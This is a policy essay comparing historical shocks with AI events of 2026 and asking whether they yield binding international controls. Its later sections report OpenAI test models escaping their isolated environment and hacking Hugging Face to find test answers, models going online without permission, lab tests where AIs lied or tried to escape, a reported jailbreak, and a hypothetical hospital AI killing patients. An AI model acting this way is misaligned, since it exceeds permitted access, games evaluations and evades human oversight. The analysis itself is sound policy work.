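
WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, forced them to cancel appointments and cost the health service £92 million. A security researcher working alone stopped the spread that evening by buying a web domain the software was checking for.

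Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but very little happened internationally. In June 2017, a month after the attack, a UN group of government experts on state conduct in cyberspace ended its talks without agreeing on a report. The American and British governments didn't formally blame North Korea until December.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the weak international response to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. They also suggest that the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits, although the UN norms they refer to date from 2015. The response was probably also weak because the attackers used a software flaw that the American National Security Agency had found and kept for its own hacking. Governments that rely on such flaws have little reason to ban their use. The same problem could arise after an AI-assisted attack if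 the strongest states want similar tools.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, governments set up a body in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and it finished its proposal on 16 April 2025 after 13 formal rounds. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the declaration. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly that "we're not going to participate in that" (UN Geneva, 2025).

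Adoption did not make the agreement binding. It still lacks an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what vaccines and other benefits they will get in return. States can sign the agreement only after the assembly adopts this annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. So in December 2026 it had no signatures or ratifications. The WHO says the agreement will enter into force thirty days after the sixtieth ratification.

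Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, more than seven years after the emergency began. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports from the November session that African governments hold that access to pathogens and a share in the benefits must go together. Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign contracts before getting access. In response to the argument that companies can often find a pathogen's genetic sequence anyway, Pakistan said this is no substitute for lawful and traceable access.

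The Chernobyl negotiators left their hardest dispute, over a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons, out of the convention, and the rest entered into force within weeks. The pandemic negotiators postponed their hardest dispute but made the whole agreement depend on settling it. They could therefore announce a success in 2025, but the agreement binds no one until they resolve the dispute.

A less ambitious change became law sooner, but it still took more than five and a half years. In June 2024, governments adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, an existing binding instrument that covers outbreaks. The amendments took effect for most states in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

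### Two lists of conditions

Some writers on AI policy have tried to work out from such cases what a shock needs in order to produce an agreement. Ben Norman, who compared nuclear, environmental and health crises, arrived at five conditions:

- a trusted institution that already exists and has technical expertise;
- clear evidence of what caused the event;
- harm that crosses borders;
- governments whose incentives point the same way;
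- a solution that is ready to use.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to the 2008 crisis succeeded because four conditions held together. The harm fell on all the major economies at once, capable institutions already existed, and officials shared an understanding of how the crisis was spreading. Authority was also concentrated, so central banks and finance ministries could act without the usual vetoes.

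The lists overlap on institutions, and clear attribution is similar to shared understanding. The table shows how the main fast cases score on each condition, though several scores are debatable.

| Condition | Chernobyl conventions | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Resolution 1373 | Syria's chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution (both lists) | Yes | No, three governments negotiated directly | Yes | Yes |
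| Clear attribution (Norman) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, Russia disputed who was responsible |
| Shared understanding (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Mostly | Only for tests above ground or under water | Partly, with no agreed definition of terrorism | Partly |
| Cross-border harm (Norman) | Yes | Yes, fallout and the risk of war | Partly | No |
| Symmetric harm (Wilkinson and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No |
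| Aligned incentives (Norman) | Yes, for warnings | Yes, for a partial ban | Yes | Yes, after a threat of force |
| Ready solution (Norman) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concentrated authority (Wilkinson and colleagues) | No, 62 states worked by consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only aligned incentives and a ready solution appear in every column, while symmetric harm appears in one. Syria fits both lists least well, because the victims were in one country and the great powers disagreed about who had killed them. The American threat of air strikes did much to bring about the agreement there, but neither list includes coercion.

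A shock can also meet the listed conditions without producing a binding agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues say the 2008 crisis met all four of their conditions, yet it produced no treaty. Their conditions may explain why governments coordinate, but not why they bind themselves. Fukushima had an institution, a clear cause and eventually a draft amendment, but the amendment failed.

Clear attribution may also matter less than it seems. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Two weeks later, a research expedition announced strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. The 1974 theory that CFCs would cause a slower, worldwide loss of ozone had been enough to negotiate on.

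Aligned incentives look like the most important condition, but they are hard to recognise beforehand. In 1962 the Soviet Union rejected a draft test ban with much the same scope as the treaty it signed a year later. In the spring of 1963, when the talks were still stuck, an observer would probably have said that incentives were not aligned. If the only evidence that incentives were aligned is that governments reached an agreement, aligned incentives can't explain why they reached it.

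The method has other weaknesses. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and there are only about ten cases, so many different lists of conditions would fit them equally well. The people who choose and score the cases also know how each one ended, so they can easily judge institutions to have been strong wherever an agreement followed. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three case studies for variety, which is sensible for drawing lessons but can't show how often a condition leads to success.

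The conditions also affect one another, since governments that agree on a cause will more easily agree on a remedy. Norman acknowledges this problem and offers the list only as a rough guide. Wilkinson and colleagues give a slightly different set of four near the start of the same chapter, with framing and incentives in place of symmetric harm and shared understanding. It is probably best to use either list to identify missing conditions before a crisis, and not to make forecasts.

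### How an AI shock would score

Despite those doubts, the conditions are useful for examining the two kinds of AI shock, illustrated earlier by the model that does a year's research in a week and the stolen model that shuts down hospitals.

| Condition | Capability jump | Security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Weak. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA | Somewhat better. Cybersecurity agencies already work across borders |
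| Clear attribution | Strong, if the developer discloses the result | Weak at first. Investigators may need months |
| Shared understanding | Weak. Experts will argue about what the result means | Moderate. The damage is plain, but the part AI played may not be |
| Cross-border harm | None yet | Strong |
| Symmetric harm | Weak. One country gains an advantage | Depends on which countries the thieves attack |
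| Aligned incentives | Weak | Moderate for protecting models, weak for limiting training |
| Ready solution | Weak. Private drafts exist, but no major power appears to have proposed one | Moderate. Security standards and criminal laws offer a start |
| Concentrated authority | Weak. Leaders may see no emergency | Moderate. Leaders can use emergency powers at home |

A security incident does better than a capability jump on nearly every criterion for producing a binding agreement, but mostly when the agreement covers remedies the incident itself suggests, such as a rule against sharing stolen model weights. An attack on hospitals, for example, doesn't obviously lead to a cap on training.

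A less clear-cut incident would be harder to attribute to AI. If an AI system that controlled hospital equipment decided that some intensive-care patients would be better off dead, and killed several thousand of them by different methods, local news might blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty software update at another. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public might have settled on another explanation, which the developer's lawyers would have strong reason to encourage. A pandemic would be even harder to attribute. Scientists have not settled how COVID-19 began, and a pathogen that someone designed with a chatbot's help might carry no sign of the chatbot's role.

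Wilkinson and colleagues think comprehensive rules are most likely to follow economic or infrastructure failures that hurt all the major powers equally. An AI fault that froze payments in New York and Shanghai on the same day would be an example. They also expect governments to coordinate more easily after a narrow technical crisis, because specialists can handle it without waiting for top-level political talks. But specialists can work quickly because they aren't asking for much, and a limit on frontier training would have to involve heads of government.

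### Sputnik and the race that followed

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit on 4 October 1957. It was a metal ball about the size of a beach ball that sent out radio beeps. It hurt nobody, so it is a nearly pure example of a capability jump.

American officials already knew that Soviet rockets were improving. Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August. The admiral in charge of US naval research dismissed Sputnik as a lump of iron that almost anyone could launch. But much of the public concluded that a rocket that could carry a satellite over America could also carry a nuclear warhead there.

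The United States responded by trying to catch up. In 1958 it founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress passed a law putting large sums into teaching science, mathematics and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had more than tripled by 1959. Politicians also warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, but by 1961 satellite photographs suggested that the United States was ahead.

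A capability jump in AI could have a similar effect. It shows competitors that something is possible, which makes investing in copying it less risky, and it makes the potential gains look larger. It creates no victims to demand restraint, while the military and companies have obvious uses for more money. And a government that has just been surprised will tend to assume the worst about how far behind it is.

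The other problem is where to set the limit. A freeze at the present level would keep the leader ahead and legally bind its rival to second place. A cap high enough for the rival to catch up would eliminate the leader's advantage and allow both to keep racing. The test ban of 1963 partly avoided this problem because the two superpowers had already tested extensively. China, which had not yet exploded a bomb, refused to join, and so did France, which had begun testing only in 1960.

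Binding law did eventually follow Sputnik. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, entered into force on 10 October 1967, just over ten years after the launch. A jump in AI capability could also frighten the leading country, especially if its own scientists said they were losing control of the system. The leader and its rival would then share a danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis. But both governments would have to see the event as a threat to themselves, and the Soviet government saw Sputnik as a triumph.

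### Should anyone rely on a warning shot?

Some people who worry about AI doubt that a useful shock will arrive. *Will there be warning shots?* is a 2025 online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. According to the supplement, such a system would not make a clumsy first attempt that gave people time to respond. Danger also might not grow in visible steps, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't do a tenth of the damage.

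That argument depends on contested views about superintelligence. Even someone who accepts it should expect weaker systems to cause accidents and help criminals, and one of those incidents could lead to a control. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a disaster caused by a weaker AI may instead lead to measures against the wrong danger, or even to faster development. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, companies could say that the world now needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed. This seems plausible, and the hospital attack raises the same problem for a training cap.

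A shock might also come too late. A severe pandemic would take up most of a government's attention while AI laboratories carried on almost as usual. More damaging events may make governments more willing to act but less able to. Preparation can shorten the delay after a shock, but it can't help if the first unmistakable event is also irreversible.

An event serves as a warning only if people interpret it as one. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so one person can call it a narrow escape and another can call it proof that the safeguards work. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, people sometimes argued around 2010 that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Laboratory tests have since produced examples of both, but they drew little response. Many of the tests were contrived and the systems' attempts failed, which made the results easy to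 dismiss.

COVID-19 is the sceptics' best example. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts already worried about accidents in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many researchers then thought it at least possible that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic. Yet such research continued largely unrestricted around the world as of August 2025, according to the supplement. A ban on the riskiest work might have been expected whatever the pandemic's origin, since few laboratories do it. The argument over the origin may even have made a ban harder to enact, because it turned laboratory safety into a partisan issue.

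People can interpret an event correctly if they have been told beforehand what to look for. ChatGPT startled many people because they had firm expectations about what computers could do. Governments also don't always wait to agree on the cause before acting, as the ozone and Syrian cases show.

Finally, governments may get used to AI in small steps. Drones first drop tear gas, then support infantry, then take a position with no soldiers present, and each step looks like a modest advance. New models arrive so often that a casual news reader may not notice which ones matter.

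Gradual change has sometimes helped, however. The 1954 hydrogen bomb test began nine years of public pressure that ended in the test ban. Years of argument over CFCs had already produced a framework convention when the ozone hole was discovered. Shocks that seem to fail can leave behind guidelines, inspectors and people who know one another, which make the next response quicker. But both processes took about a decade, and frontier AI changes a great deal in one year.

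After an AI accident, a government could struggle to write a precise rule because nobody could say which feature of the system was at fault. It might have to choose a blunt limit instead, such as a compute threshold. Some people think accidents are valuable mainly to engineers, who can study a real failure and prevent the next, which is largely how aviation became safe. *Will there be warning shots?* accepts that engineers can learn this way but doubts that the same applies to AI. When a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every part and could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

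The sceptics accept that a shock could work. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that the United States overthrew the government of Iraq after the attacks of September 2001, even though Iraq had little to do with them, because some American officials already wanted to. Politicians who were ready could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. This is a rather alarming precedent, since the invasion rested on false claims about Iraqi weapons. It suggests that people who are prepared can present almost any policy, including a bad one, as the response to a shock.

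Both camps therefore want people to prepare, and they disagree mostly about what to attempt in the meantime. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding rules for frontier AI are close to impossible until a crisis changes the politics, so they focus on preparing for one. The sceptics want governments to halt frontier development now and fear that talk of future warnings will become an excuse for delay. The historical cases can't show whether governments would agree to a halt today, but they give some support to preparation, because in all four fast cases somebody had written much of the text before the shock.

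## What did the AI shocks of 2026 produce?

Both a capability jump and a security incident occurred in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that the company let only selected organisations use it. In July, models that its rival OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. By 5 December neither event had led to a binding international control. The toughest response was an American order in June that cut off access to two models worldwide, and it lasted 18 days. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither measure would count as a control even if it were binding.

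| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview |
| 14 May | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| 19 May | China confirms that the two governments will hold talks on AI |
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on frontier AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, to the public |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off |
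| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises the first alert about models under test |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its order, and access starts to return the next day |
| 11–12 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
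| 25 September | Trump and Xi end a summit in Washington with an agreement on AI talks and an incident channel |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Mythos counts as a capability jump because people were reacting to what it could do, not to anything it had done. Its new ability was finding and exploiting software flaws, so the danger was easier to see than with ChatGPT. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Just before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, supported putting AI on the agenda. It noted that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and it expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

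The Chinese government had its own reason to talk. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought officials in Beijing worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits the timing, and Mythos probably helped get AI discussed in May.

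The two governments described the result differently. Bessent announced that they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings. When a reporter asked on 15 May how the two countries would cooperate on AI, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied only that everyone should promote AI's open and inclusive development. Four days later, he confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

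Both governments confirmed the talks, but the only evidence for a protocol is Bessent's statement. A protocol could have become a control, because a rule that kept models away from certain people would limit the models' transfer. Even Bessent described it as something still to be set up, and neither government's statement created a legal duty.

### The executive order of 2 June

The first domestic US response, an executive order from Trump, came less than nine weeks after Mythos. The law firm Lewis Brisbois names new frontier models as the catalyst for the order, and calls it a marked departure for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day. Mythos was only part of the reason for the order. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of debate within the administration between officials worried about cyberattacks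 and those worried about slowing the industry.

People worried about slowing the industry got much of what they wanted. Trump withdrew an earlier version of the executive order over fears that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order he signed gives federal agencies work to do, but developers can choose whether to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order prohibits any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

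### Two models withdrawn in an evening

Ten days later the government took a much more forceful step, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while still tightly limiting access to the more capable Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, and it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued it, using its powers over exports on national security grounds. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers, and did so that night.

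Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security authorities but did not give specific details of the concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so the jailbreak explanation comes from the company that received the order.

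Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued against withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds, saying that the same standard, applied to everyone, would essentially stop all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share. But the company also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, so it was objecting partly to how officials had acted.

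On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the order and that access would begin to return the next day. The developer Willison (2026) reproduced the announcement, which gives no reason for lifting the order.

The June order was a control in the sense used here, because it limited who could use a frontier model, and it was legally binding on Anthropic. It had effects in every country where Anthropic had customers, but it was not an international control, because no other government had accepted an obligation and no other developer had to do anything. Anthropic could also keep training new models. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* called the order the most significant American step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

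### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. OpenAI later reported that the models had obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and that OpenAI customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June a security tool alerted it to suspicious activity by models being tested, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Another team had seen models going online without permission a month earlier.

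Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent was responsible but not whose model the agent used. Three days later, a new alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and called the incident unprecedented.

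Attribution took five days from the first public notice, while an investigation might take months. It was quick because OpenAI had records of what its models had done and chose to come forward. Hugging Face hadn't identified the model by itself, and a criminal group or foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to come forward.

The earlier delay is more worrying for anyone designing a duty to notify. OpenAI made its first public admission 24 days after its first alert, and for most of that time the people who could have raised the alarm didn't understand what they were seeing. The head of the Soviet delegation after Chernobyl gave a similar explanation for his country's silence. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would probably have gone unused on 27 June, because the staff on call did not think they had an incident.

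On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excludes the June alert, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI, which was fairly frank about them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) described the incident as a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

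OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible for the breach, delayed some training of its most advanced models, and postponed the release of one called Astra. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. There is no public sign that the federal government ordered OpenAI to stop or withdraw anything because of the breach.

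Oddly, the federal government did more in June, when it forced two models off the market, apparently over a reported jailbreak with no known victim. When models actually broke into another company in July, the developer imposed the main restrictions on itself. The reason may be partly legal. Export powers are useful for cutting off foreign users, but the model that drove the July breach was an internal prototype with no customers.

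### What the two governments agreed in Washington

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's account the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which listed AI seventh of eight items.

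The wording is close but not identical. The American column follows the sentences quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said China had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list calls the technology AI.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries "established" an SI Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
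| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Date for the channel to open | None | None |

This is the best-documented international result of the year, because each government published its own summary and the two agree on every point of substance. It is still only a political commitment, and neither summary mentions a legal duty, a deadline for the channel or anything a state must report.

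In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese or American laboratory lost control of a model, its government could stay silent without breaking any published rule.

The channel may also be less of an institution than its name suggests. Yang (2026), in the opinion article *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff, and considers the summit a missed opportunity. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* acknowledged that there had been no major breakthrough, but thought the working groups set up at the summit could help stop disputes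 from getting worse.

Bessent's protocol on keeping models from non-state actors was the only idea from May that came close to a limit. It doesn't appear in either September passage on AI, though it may have survived as a subject for the talks. A promise to communicate replaced it in the published wording.

### What they said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The outcome on AI is harder to establish than September's, because most of it reached the public through interviews and press reports.

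Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives both versions. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin an offensive.

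Both versions are based on Bessent's account. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish such guardrails and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. It listed no specific guardrails. Officials may announce some when the two leaders meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but neither country yet has a public commitment to comply with or violate.

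Meanwhile, the United States kept adding its own controls. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Companies that ignore export rules can face penalties, but neither president risks anything comparable by ignoring what they said in Shenzhen.

### Counting the days

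The table shows the time from each event to the response that followed, though the event may not have caused the response. Mythos appeared in April, so intervals that start with it are counted from April 1 and are upper limits.

| From | To | Time | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | China confirms AI talks | Under 7 weeks | No |
| Mythos | Executive order | Under 9 weeks | Federal agencies only |
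| Mythos | Order against Anthropic's models | Under 11 weeks | Yes, Anthropic |
| Public release of Fable 5 | The same order | 3 days | Yes, Anthropic |
| OpenAI's first alert | Hugging Face's disclosure | 19 days | No |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI's admission | 5 days | No |
| OpenAI's admission | Technical report | 36 days | No |
| OpenAI's admission | UN Security Council briefing | 64 days | No |
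| OpenAI's admission | Agreement on an incident channel | 66 days | No |
| OpenAI's admission | Shenzhen meeting | 121 days | No |

On 23 September, nine weeks after the admission, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports. The briefing created no obligations, but it put the subject before a body that can bind every UN member and had done so in Resolution 1373.

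National action was much faster than international action, and it was the only kind that restricted a company. The Commerce Department could act with one letter under its existing powers, without persuading China, publishing its evidence or defining what makes a model dangerous. These shortcuts also explain much of what was wrong with the order. Anthropic's customers lost two products overnight for a reason that nobody would state officially, and the restriction ended less than three weeks later with as little explanation. A treaty made this way would be hard to defend in any parliament.

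International action was also slow compared with the earlier cases. States adopted the Chernobyl conventions 153 days after the reactor exploded. The 153rd day after OpenAI's admission is 21 December 2026, and neither the US nor China has published a draft of anything similar. Their agreement to set up a channel came sooner than the 1963 hotline agreement, which the US and the Soviet Union signed 241 days after Kennedy's broadcast. But the US and the Soviet Union had settled the technical details by then, while the US and China have agreed only that a channel should exist.

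AI shocks could still produce binding rules. The two in 2026, an alarming demonstration and a contained break-in, put fairly little pressure on governments to agree a treaty. Unlike the shocks that led to the fast agreements, neither killed anyone or brought rivals close to war.

### What the July breach added

Most of the September agreement was under way before the Hugging Face breach, although it came two months after the breach and dealt with AI incidents. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, records that at the state dinner in Beijing on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September. CSIS was already expecting the two to meet four times in 2026. China confirmed the AI talks on 19 May, 63 days before OpenAI admitted anything. Without the breach, Xi would almost certainly still have come to Washington, and the two governments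 would probably still have announced a dialogue.

That leaves the incident channel, which the public statements in May did not mention. Bessent talked then about keeping models out of the wrong hands. In September, according to Berkowitz, the channel was a priority for him in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and Yang describes it as an American proposal. The breach is a natural explanation for the change. It involved no thief or terrorist, so a rule about non-state actors would not have helped, but a way for one government to tell another that a model had escaped would at least have been relevant.

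There are other explanations for the crisis line. The idea was already around in May, when the DigiChina contributor listed crisis communication among the things China had an incentive to support. Many people also suggest a crisis line first when two nuclear powers are afraid of an accident. And by September there was more to worry about than the Hugging Face breach. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic over safety, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced that they would slow down. The breach may have contributed to that worry, which would make its indirect effect larger, but neither government mentions the breach in its wording on the channel.

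The breach probably added one sentence to the outcome of a summit that was going to discuss AI anyway, or made that sentence appear sooner. Its effect on companies was clearer. OpenAI changed its training and testing because of the breach and said so.

The breach probably explains even less of the November talks. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen sounds like an extension of that principle to other military operations. If Bessent described it correctly, the agreement is useful, but it addresses a different danger from Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, neither of which involved machines giving military orders.

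The capability jump seems to have moved governments more than the security incident did, although the conditions drawn from earlier crises suggested the incident would matter more. Mythos helped put AI on the agenda in Beijing, prompted an executive order from a president who disliked regulating AI, and led within weeks to a binding order against a closely related model. The breach led to a subpoena from one American state and perhaps a channel. One reason may be that officials could picture someone using Mythos to attack a bank or power station, which made it frightening in the way an incident is. A jump in mathematics or in AI research might not have frightened them in that way.

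The other reason is probably that the breach did little damage outside the industry. Hugging Face contained it, OpenAI took responsibility within a week, and the two companies soon worked together on repairs. Both are based in the United States, so neither government had a foreign attacker to accuse.

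## What do the United States and China want, and could a shock change it?

The United States wants to stay ahead in AI and to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals, terrorists and rivals. China wants to catch up and to help write whatever rules emerge. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on its own frontier developers. Both say they worry about AI escaping human control. A shock could change what they would sign if it made this worry stronger than their wish to lead, but a different shock could make them compete harder.

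### Washington's position

Trump stated his position on AI regulation most clearly at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, a few hours before he met Xi. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful handling. He told the other leaders that the United States opposed regulation that would control or stifle it, "and we won't allow that to happen, frankly". The quotations come from Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

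Bloomberg reported that Trump opposes "robust" regulation, but *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu, reported that he opposes "globalist" regulation. "Globalist" fits his record better, since his own administration forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. It would also leave more room for an agreement, because a president who dislikes rules made by international bodies might still accept a deal he had negotiated with Xi himself. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's account of their meeting includes Trump calling for cooperation on AI but describes no safety mechanism.

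A new American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen talks. Chinese companies had been getting around chip export limits by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with owners there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

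The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS, 2026). The rule cuts off Chinese companies, yet Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, which cover safety. American officials may see no contradiction, because both policies keep powerful AI away from people they don't trust.

### Beijing's position

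In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had given more detail in July at an AI conference in Shanghai, where he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In the next sentence of that speech, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others.

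Chinese officials regularly use this phrase to criticise American export controls, though Xi didn't mention chips. He made a milder version of the complaint to the Pacific leaders in November, when he asked for a "nondiscriminatory environment for cooperation" on innovation (Xi, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

China has also been denied access to some of the most advanced American models. By July Anthropic had let 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to fix flaws in their software. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to Brookings.

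Beijing has its own reasons to resist foreign involvement in its AI industry. Foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres could see which restricted chips are there. Almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. Brookings warns that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to hold China back.

"Human control" is a vague phrase, and it wouldn't require any company to stop training AI models. But since 2023 the Chinese government has required companies to submit models for content security tests before releasing them to the public, according to the news site Domino Theory. Washington has no such power in ordinary law. The tests are largely about politics and social order, but a regulator that already sees each model before release could probably add a safety test faster than a government starting from nothing.

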